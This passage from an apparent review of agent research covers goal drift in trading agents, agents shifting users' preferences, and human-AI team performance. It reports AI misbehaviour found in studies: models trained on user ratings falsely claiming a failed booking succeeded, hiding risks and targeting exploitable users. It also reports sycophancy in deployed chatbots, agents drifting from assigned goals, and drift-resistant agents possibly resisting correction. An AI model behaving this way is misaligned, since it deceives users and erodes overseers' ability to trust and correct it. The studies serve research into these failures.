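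The model may also drift because it copies the pattern of its earlier behaviour. To test this, the researchers replaced the agent's replies during the temporary phase with random strings. An agent that only copied the pattern would produce more nonsense and fail to use its tools. Drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to be the most affected. But most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. Copying nonsense may also differ from continuing to pursue a plausible goal.

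Pattern-matching would explain why the second test was harder. An agent under pressure can keep to its goal by repeating what it did last quarter, but after the temporary phase, repeating itself is the wrong thing to do.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When told to maximise profits, these models barely drifted over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. The new models could read everything GPT-4o mini had done, and their system message still stated the original goal.

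Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued the drift and made it worse. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting generally recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a harder version of the test, GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal and then failed to switch back. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered from this within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks.

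A model's general tendency to obey the system message didn't predict these results well. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following the system message when a user contradicted it, yet it readily adopted the drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user instead, but they switched goals immediately when Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the system message partway through a run.

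The pressure test used the history of one GPT-4o mini run, so other histories might have a weaker or stronger effect. The effect was weaker when agents ranked patients in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered. That task mainly involved sorting a list, which leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may recover more often. Still, developers often let one agent continue another's work, and a model that passes a test from a clean start may behave differently when it takes over work that has already gone wrong.

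### Keeping an agent on course

The best-supported remedy for drift is to state the goal more forcefully. When Arike and colleagues told agents that the assigned goal was their only one and that they should ignore the competing goal, drift under pressure fell significantly for every model and both goals. In the second test, most agents still drifted even though all of them had the stronger wording.

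Clearer wording can also help. Menon and colleagues explicitly told the agent that it had to use its whole budget, including money already in stocks. GPT-5-mini then recovered consistently after taking over from the drifting agent, which it hadn't done before. The other models improved little or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got slightly worse. Some apparent drift may therefore come from a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction.

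Evidence for reminding the agent of its goal along the way is weaker. Arike and colleagues had GPT-4o mini continue runs started by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose reasoning may have contained more reminders of the real goal. GPT-4o mini drifted less than when it continued its own runs, and Claude drifted more when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant, and Claude still did much better than GPT-4o mini in both cases.

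Neither study tested written plans or regular checkpoints with a person. A written plan would give the partners something like Grosz and Kraus's shared recipe, and a new agent could start from it instead of reading the old agent's entire history. If pattern-matching causes drift, starting from the plan should reduce it, unless the plan already reflects the old agent's drift.

At a checkpoint, the person could ask the agent what its goal is. In the 2025 experiments, models that drifted more also stated the wrong goal more often. But several of the newer models identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it, so the person would also need to look at the portfolio. They would need to check both what the agent has done and what it has left undone, since drift through inaction is more common. Checkpoints also require the person to pay attention, and most of Anthropic's testers approved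 a dangerous command when they were supposed to be checking.

### When an agent should let go of a goal

An agent that never drifted from its goal would also be dangerous if the goal were wrong. Menon and colleagues warn that such an agent may resist correction. They add that deception by today's agents is limited partly because the agents can't pursue a goal steadily for long. Better resistance to drift would let agents pursue harmful goals steadily as well as good ones.

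Whether drift is bad depends on the goal. In the emergency-room test, the agent's instructions were to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure on it included messages from the administration and the deaths of critically ill patients. An agent that then treated the sickest first received a worse score. It had drifted by the study's definition, but many people would prefer it to an agent that kept to its instructions.

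The theories of shared action do not treat every change of goal as a failure. Bratman expects a rational planner to keep a plan until new information arrives, and then possibly to reconsider it. Levesque and colleagues let partners drop a goal when the reason for it has gone, provided both come to know this. By these standards, an agent has drifted if it abandons its goal because it has repeated the wrong action 30 times. It would not be drift for an agent to learn of a pension fund's shortfall and ask its manager whether the goal still stands, although neither study gave agents credit for asking.

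## What should an agent do when people's goals change?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that rule and order fast food. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this case to ask which of a person's wishes an agent should follow when those wishes conflict over time.

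Alice's new request could have at least three explanations:

- **Her goal is the same, but someone has learned more about it.** Perhaps she never meant the rule to cover birthdays, or her doctor has told her that the diagnosis was wrong.
- **Her goal has changed.** She still thinks fast food is bad for her, but she now cares more about enjoying her meals.
- **The assistant changed her goal.** It has played down her health worries for weeks, because she was more satisfied when it did.

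Alice might type the same message in all three cases. In an assistance game the goal never changes, so an agent built for one can only treat the message as more evidence about that goal. She might also type it just because she is hungry. Carroll and colleagues think that a passing appetite or a new belief generally shouldn't count as a change of goal, but current methods of learning a reward function can't reliably distinguish these from a change in what someone values.

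### Rewards that change during the task

To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It extends the ordinary decision process with a set Θ of reward parameters. Each θ in Θ represents everything about the person that affects how they judge an outcome, including their moods and beliefs. The transition function

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a changes the state from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. The agent's actions can therefore change the person as well as their surroundings.

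Each θ has its own reward function, which can score any step, even one that happens while the person has a different θ. Today, for example, Alice can judge the fast food she may want next month. Before an agent can maximise total reward, someone has to decide which θ's reward function to use for each step.

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The conflict resembles the one between the three housemates who shared a robot, except that the agent's actions help determine which of these reward functions the person ends up with.

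### How an agent gains by changing Bob

In the paper's main example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original views. The table shows the score each version of Bob gives to one step.

| | Agent does nothing | Agent shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
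| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the agent maximises real-time reward, which means each step is scored by what Bob wants at that step. Influencing him gives a reward of -100 at the first step and 100 at every later one, while doing nothing gives 10 at every step. Over two steps, influence totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. The agent therefore influences Bob whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, even though he is strongly against it at the start.

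A defender of real-time reward could say that Bob is better off with 800 than with 100 only by assuming that both versions of Bob use the same scale. That is no easier to establish than it was for the housemates. Each version could also exaggerate to outweigh the other, and would have no reason to stop.

In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the agent's behavior is harder to defend. The person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing the person and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. The agent influences the person, even though both versions of the person prefer inaction, because the influenced version scores both actions higher.

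### Locking in the first answer

Scoring every step by Bob's initial wishes protects him if the agent learns those wishes while he still holds his original views. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the agent will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest for reasons unrelated to the agent, it will draw him back in against his current wishes. Relearning his wishes every month may not help, because he may only repeat the wishes that the agent has kept in place.

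Both problems could arise in Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues imagine a player who enjoys delivering soups and doesn't care for handling onions, but who comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so someone who enjoys handling onions can get more pleasure from each soup. A robot that maximises real-time reward could block the plates until the player gives up and learns to like handling onions. A robot that maximises the player's initial wishes could stop them from ever picking up an onion, in case they came to like it.

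Following someone's initial wishes can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into becoming a poet and keeps him in that life.

### Eight objectives and their problems

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each with a different answer to the question of whose judgment counts.

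| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influences Bob if it plans more than two steps ahead |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influences Bob even if it plans only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early wishes and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the agent | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
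| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the agent may not alter how their wishes develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Misses long-term harm and limits what the agent can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers right | Someone has to choose that version, and serving it can still change the person |
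| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward gives the agent the most freedom to manipulate, because it judges the agent only by the preferences the person ends up with, which the agent can shape. After one step, the converted Bob scores the influence at 100, while the original Bob would have scored inaction at 10.

Unambiguous desirability is the most cautious of the eight. The agent may follow a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one that no other policy improves on for every version. This permits some useful influence. If Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, the agent may encourage either career. It may not influence Bob, because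 the original Bob objects. But the rule gives a veto even to versions of the person who would exist only if the agent created them. If the assistant could turn Alice into someone who hates advice about food, that hypothetical Alice could block advice that the real one wants.

A better formula may not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the agent to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but an objective based only on the numbers must treat them alike. The model leaves out the facts that distinguish them, such as whether the new wishes come from better health or from false beliefs.

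### What a shorter planning horizon fixes

An agent that plans only one or two steps ahead leaves the original Bob alone, since it has no time to recover the initial loss of 100. It also can't discover influence that takes longer than its planning horizon. But Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of problems with one irreversible change, a real-time agent with a long enough horizon will always influence the person if the average reward afterwards is higher than it could otherwise be.

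However, some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes readers trust the site less later, so an agent with a short horizon recommends it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. But a recommender that plans further ahead could also learn to make people addicted, so lengthening the horizon may replace one kind of bad influence with another.

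It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, choosing the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If its developers keep retraining it on the resulting sessions, it can gradually learn the same policy as an agent that plans the whole session.

### Training on users' reactions

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warned that training on human approval probably gives a language model an incentive to win approval by any means, including manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a small, safety-trained model's conversations and retrained the model on those ratings.

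In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the model learned to leave out the risks. The second setting is closest to Bob's case, though Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic.

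The model also learned which users to manipulate. When only 2% of users in a therapy setting were easy to exploit, it encouraged those users' harmful wishes and gave the rest proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, since they rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. In the therapy setting, the harmful behaviour remained even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data, although the model scored better on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model only switched from lying to subtler attempts to put users off the trip.

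Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. But the conversations lasted only one or two turns, and when Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, training was too unstable to make the manipulation noticeably worse. The ratings were simulated, so they can't measure how many real people would reward such behaviour.

### Evidence from deployed chatbots

Meta has trained a chatbot on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model from the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people left on about 0.1% of messages. They combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on Love reactions received 28% more of them than the ordinary version, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell in separate tests. Optimizing too strongly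 for Love reactions could also produce a model that kept ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a similar problem at OpenAI. The company attributed an episode of excessive sycophancy to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check.

These cases show that users' reactions can change a chatbot, but not that the chatbot then changed what users wanted. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question by examining 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it could distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential for distortion most often involved beliefs, and even that appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

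In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than usual, but those with signs that someone's value judgments or actions had actually been distorted were rated lower than usual. Some people sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A model trained on ratings given before the regret would learn to write more of these messages. The researchers saw only the conversations, so they couldn't compare people's values before and after.

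Two later studies suggest that human ratings aren't the main source of ordinary sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

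*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that people's preferred responses were only slightly more agreeable than the alternatives, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points across three datasets. The gap was often largest where agreeing was appropriate. Personal information had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. An assistant that remembers Alice's tastes may therefore be more likely to agree with her when it shouldn't.

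Developers can't expect to remove sycophancy just by leaving user ratings out of training. But neither study repeatedly retrained a model on the reactions of the people it was talking to, so their findings don't contradict Williams and colleagues' results.

### Which Alice has authority?

Philosophers and economists have long argued about how to choose for a person who changes, and Carroll and colleagues review much of that debate. One position is Parfit's present-aim theory, in which a person's current aims should guide what they do, with no special weight for their future aims. On this view, the assistant should order the fast food, because Alice is the one who will eat it and refusing treats her as less than an adult. But this view gives a brief craving as much weight as a settled change of mind, and it allows an assistant that has worn down her resolve to act on the change.

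Others would have the agent follow the earlier commitment. The economist Robert Strotz noted in 1955 that people who expect to abandon their plans can bind themselves in advance, and Thomas Schelling later described how they turn to others to enforce their rules. Alice did this when she predicted that she would ask for fast food and told the assistant what to do about it, so an assistant that gives in has failed at the job she gave it. But if her doctor has since given her the all-clear, refusing would enforce a rule that no longer serves its purpose. Bratman's rational planner, from the previous section, would reconsider at that point.

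On a third view, the assistant should follow Alice's considered judgment, meaning what she would want if she were calm and well informed. This explains why the doctor's news should count and the craving perhaps shouldn't. However, the assistant can't ask Alice what she would want in that state, so it has to guess, and the guess is easy to abuse. When Williams and colleagues had their manipulative models write out their reasoning, the models almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user.

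The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that influence is acceptable if the person approves of it both before and after. This test needs only opinions the person actually holds. Unambiguous desirability extends the idea to whole policies. Asking only afterwards isn't enough, because Bob is delighted once he has been converted. Pettigrew's test rules out what happened to Bob, but it also rules out nudging Diana, who objects beforehand. She could solve this by telling the trainer on a good day to ignore her on a bad one, which is the kind of commitment Alice made.

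### Commitments with a way out

A practical compromise would be to let Alice cancel her rule, but only after a delay that she chose when she made it. Suppose nine in ten of her requests to cancel come from cravings and the other one from a lasting change of mind. If 5% of cravings and 95% of lasting changes survive a 24-hour wait, then a request that she repeats the next day reflects a lasting change with probability

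0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 68%,

up from 10% before the wait. A longer delay would filter out more cravings but would also leave her stuck for longer with a rule she no longer wants.

The delay should apply only to requests that loosen the rule. An instruction to stop what the assistant is doing should take effect at once, and so should a request in an emergency, for example if Alice has diabetes and needs sugar quickly. The harm from a mistaken refusal also depends on how much the assistant controls. Alice can place the order herself if the assistant only declines to do it, but a refusal is much harder to get around if the assistant manages her bank account and blocks the payment.

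Waiting a day doesn't help if the assistant caused the change, because the effects of weeks of reassurance can last longer. Developers could reduce the assistant's incentive to change Alice's wishes by not rewarding it for her satisfaction after they change. The assistant could also keep a record of what it has told her about her health and show her the original reasons for the rule when she asks to cancel it.

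It would help most to ask Alice at the start what should count as a good reason to change her mind. She would probably accept news from her doctor, but not repeated attempts by the assistant to reassure her. She can't foresee every reason, though, and she may later disagree with the ones she listed.

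## Do people and agents do better together than apart?

Suppose a person scores 60 out of 100 on a task alone, an agent scores 80 alone, and the two score 75 together. A company that compared the team only with the person would see a 15-point gain and call it a success, even though the agent would score 5 points higher alone.

If H, A and T are the scores of the person, the agent and the team, then

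human augmentation = T − H,

human-AI synergy = T − max(H, A).

Here augmentation is 15 and synergy is −5. Comparing the team with the agent alone is the same as measuring synergy when the agent is the stronger partner. When the person is stronger, a team can beat the agent and still do worse than the person alone.

### How a team loses to its better member

Suppose the task has 100 questions, the two partners make mistakes independently, and the person chooses between their own answer and the agent's. On average, both are right on 48 questions, only the agent on 32, only the person on 12, and neither on 8.

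The team would score 92 if the person always chose correctly, and 80 if the person always accepted the agent's answer. A team that scores 75 has chosen correctly on 27 of the 44 questions where only one partner was right. That is 61%, which is better than a coin toss but still leaves the team below the agent's own score. To beat the agent, the person would have to choose correctly on more than 32 of the 44, or 73%.

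### The evidence up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Average effect |
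|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, when the person is better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI is better alone | −0.54 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or image. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, too few to show that the gain in those tasks was real, but the difference between the two task types was statistically significant.

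Two of the experiments used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, people chose correctly in about 60% of the hotel cases where only one of the two was right, and in about 86% of such bird cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A habit of sticking with one's own answer might also explain part of the difference, since it does little harm when the person is more accurate than the AI.

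In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance, so the negative average mostly describes that one way of working together. The analysis also left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where a team might help most.

### Do newer systems change the result?

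Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI, so *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for newer studies, read them and extract the results. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, and the pattern was the same as in the earlier experiments. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

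The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so its results are probably a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. Teams did better when the partners divided the work, although the experiments in which they did so may have differed in other ways.

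*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found the opposite in data from 667 people who answered questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People got 55.5% right alone, GPT-4o 71% and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B 39%. With either model, the team scored higher than the person or the AI did alone. Conversation raised people's scores by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't only copying its answers.

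Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received the AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, these people did worse than people without advice. Talking to the AI may therefore let people find mistakes they would accept in a finished recommendation.

Conversation probably isn't the whole explanation, since many of the generative systems in the 2026 meta-analysis presumably allowed it too. Results also depend on the person. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI can't be predicted from how well they do alone. People whose messages showed a better grasp of what information the AI had did better when working with it, but this advantage didn't extend to working alone.

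Teams have also outperformed both partners in a business task. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a language model revised the orders proposed by a standard stock-control algorithm, and a person then made the final decision. These teams scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the algorithm with only a person and the algorithm with only the language model. Results like this show that synergy is possible, but the averages suggest that designers can't assume it without testing.

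### Collaborative Gym

Answering a question is a short task with a clear score. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) studied longer tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data. The person and the agent shared a workspace, such as a text editor, and either could act or send a message at any time.

In the study with real users, 99 people completed 150 sessions with an agent based on GPT-4o. They then compared the team's result with what the agent had produced alone.

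| Task | Team's result preferred | Satisfaction with the collaboration (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 3.78 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 4.06 |
| Related-work section | 66% | 3.06 |

The agent working alone saw only the opening request, so it couldn't learn what else the user wanted. People may also favour a plan they helped to write. The study therefore shows that access to the user improved the user's opinion of the agent's work. It can't show synergy, because nobody did the tasks without the agent.

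These sessions were mostly successful, but the researchers found communication failures in 65% of them and failures to keep track of the situation in 40%. Some agents didn't tell the user what they were doing or that they had finished. Others treated each message as a new task, repeated questions, or kept running failing code until the user stepped in.

Simulated users were less able to recover a session that was going badly. Shao and colleagues paired them with GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, allowing 30 steps per task. Claude finished 99% of the travel plans alone but only 68% with a simulated user. This rose to 94% when the agent first had to decide whether to act, send a message or do nothing. Much of the loss therefore came from poor coordination, which a fairly simple change could reduce.

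All four models are now old, but newer ones still have trouble collaborating. In *RealCLI* (2026), a test of agents that work through typed computer commands, Claude Opus 5 scored highest on average, at 49.2%. Some models did worse with a user involved than without one, typically because they acted on partial information. Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3 improved by asking questions and accepting corrections.

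*HAS-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's success on research tasks rose from 13.3% to 66.7% when it could interact with a user instead of relying on the written goal. But more involvement isn't always better. When the user volunteered information at a fixed point, some tasks failed because the information came too early or repeated what the agent already knew.

### When the score and the experience differ

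A team's score doesn't measure how people feel about their partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two partners. The partners were Other-Play, the learned agent described earlier, and SmartBot, which follows rules that a programmer wrote. The scores didn't differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot on nearly every question about trust, teamwork and understanding.

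The study compared only one agent of each kind, so it can't show that people prefer rule-based partners in general. But it did find that people's ratings of how well the team had played were only weakly correlated with the score, and that their ratings of the agent's play weren't significantly correlated with it. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) later looked for properties of an agent that predict whether people will like it. It compared the preferences of 241 people with measures that need no human players, such as task performance and measures from information theory and game theory. Unless such measures prove reliable, developers will have to ask people whether they enjoy working with an agent.

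People can also change how they work with an agent without changing the team's result. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, analysed 23 people who each played 20 rounds of Overcooked with the same trained agent. The people delivered a growing share of the dishes, but the team's total stayed about the same. Pairs of people improved steadily over the same number of rounds.

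McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people would rather deliver a dish than put onions in the pot. Delivering visibly earns the point, and the small bonus participants received for dishes delivered may also have drawn them to it. The agent could do most of the job alone, so what people learned barely affected the total. The researchers present the study as a demonstration of their software, and the sample is too small to establish why people switched.

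### What a good measure would include

A useful evaluation would start with all three scores, for the person, the agent and the team, and add what those scores leave out.

- **Effort.** A team that scores 75 in ten minutes may be more useful than one that scores 80 in an hour. The count should include time spent writing instructions, checking and repairing.
- **Understanding.** After the task, the person should be able to explain what the agent did and find a mistake that the researchers planted.
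- **Experience.** Researchers can ask about this with questionnaires such as those in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which drew on data from 409 people, but liking a partner is no proof that it works well.
- **Skill.** The person should repeat the task without the agent after several months, alongside a similar group that never had one.
- **Control.** The person should still be able to change the goal, stop the agent and finish the job another way.

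Skill and control are the hardest to measure, because they can decline while the team's score holds steady. In the example with 100 questions, suppose a year of relying on the agent lowers the person's own score from 60 to 50. If the person still chooses correctly 61% of the time when only one partner is right, the team's score falls from 75 to about 71, although the agent is as good as before. A company that tracked only the team's score could miss the person's decline if it switched to a better agent in the same year.

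Current evidence can't show how common this is. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 estimates don't establish how collaboration affects learning or skill retention. But *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) gives reason for concern. It compared the help that people and language models gave to a student solving brain teasers. About 48% of the models' messages gave away most of the solution, compared with about 22% of the human helpers'. On questions the student would have solved unaided, the models stepped in 72% of the time and people 37%.

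### Rewarding an agent for being unnecessary

An agent can learn to build a person's skill if training rewards it for doing so. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a coach for people learning to fly a racing drone in a simulator. The learner wants to fly well now, while the coach's objective is the learner's expected future reward if all help stopped at once:

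value of independence = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | no more help].

In an assistance game, by contrast, the agent gains by taking over whatever it does better. The coach blends its commands with the learner's:

command = λ · expert's command + (1 − λ) · learner's command.

At λ = 1 the coach flies the drone, and at λ = 0 the learner does. The coach chooses λ from moment to moment, based on its estimate of the learner's skill and on where the drone is. It trained with simulated learners who could gain skill from both successes and failures, so letting a learner miss a gate was sometimes the better choice.

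Thirty-three people trained for about 40 minutes with one of three systems and flew without help before and after. Average lap times fell by 27.9% with the coach, by 11.3% with a system that withdrew its help on a fixed schedule, and by 6.2% with one that intervened only as much as safety and success required. With 11 people in each group, the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Wang and colleagues tested people straight after training, so the study doesn't show whether the skill lasted.

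The coach's objective would be wrong for many tasks. Someone who wants a tax form filled in may not want to get good at it, and an agent that let them make mistakes so they could learn would be a nuisance. An agent has to know whether the person wants the result, the skill or both before it can decide how much to help.

### What can people add when the agent is better?

As an agent improves, correcting its answers becomes a poor use of a person's time. Suppose the agent gets 99 questions in 100 right and the person gets 60. When only one of them is right, it is almost always the agent, and the person would have to choose the right answer in 98.5% of those cases to match the agent's score.

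People can still contribute what the agent lacks. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites work by Hemmer and colleagues that attributes the gains of teams to differences in information and capability. For example, an agent that plans trips far better than a traveller does can still book the wrong hotel if it doesn't know, as she does, that her father can't climb stairs. This information advantage can shrink as agents gain access to people's messages and records, but agents can't look up preferences that people haven't formed yet.

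A person may also be better placed than an agent to do part of a job. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put an agent and a person in a maze with a shared target, and the agent decided each turn which of them should move. Models that could reliably solve the maze alone gave the person the first move about 80% of the time when the person had the shorter route, and almost never when the person had no advantage. A fall in human involvement can therefore be a sensible division of labour. The agent could compare the two routes in the maze, but at work it may be unable to tell when a person knows something useful.

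People also have reasons to stay involved that have little to do with the score. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday uses of agents. Many were happy for an agent to do much of the work but wanted to stay involved, oversee it or have the final say. People who feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling were less willing to hand it over. For example, someone who enjoys cooking loses something when a robot makes the soup, even if the soup is better.

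Letting people keep the final say can lower the score, as it did by 5 points in the first example. That loss may be acceptable when people are deciding about their own lives, but it is harder to justify when someone else is harmed, such as a patient whose doctor overrules a correct diagnosis. Someone who chooses the goal and steps in only when they know something the agent doesn't will lower the score less than someone who second-guesses every answer. They still need enough skill to recognise when to step in, and they may lose that skill if the agent does all the work.
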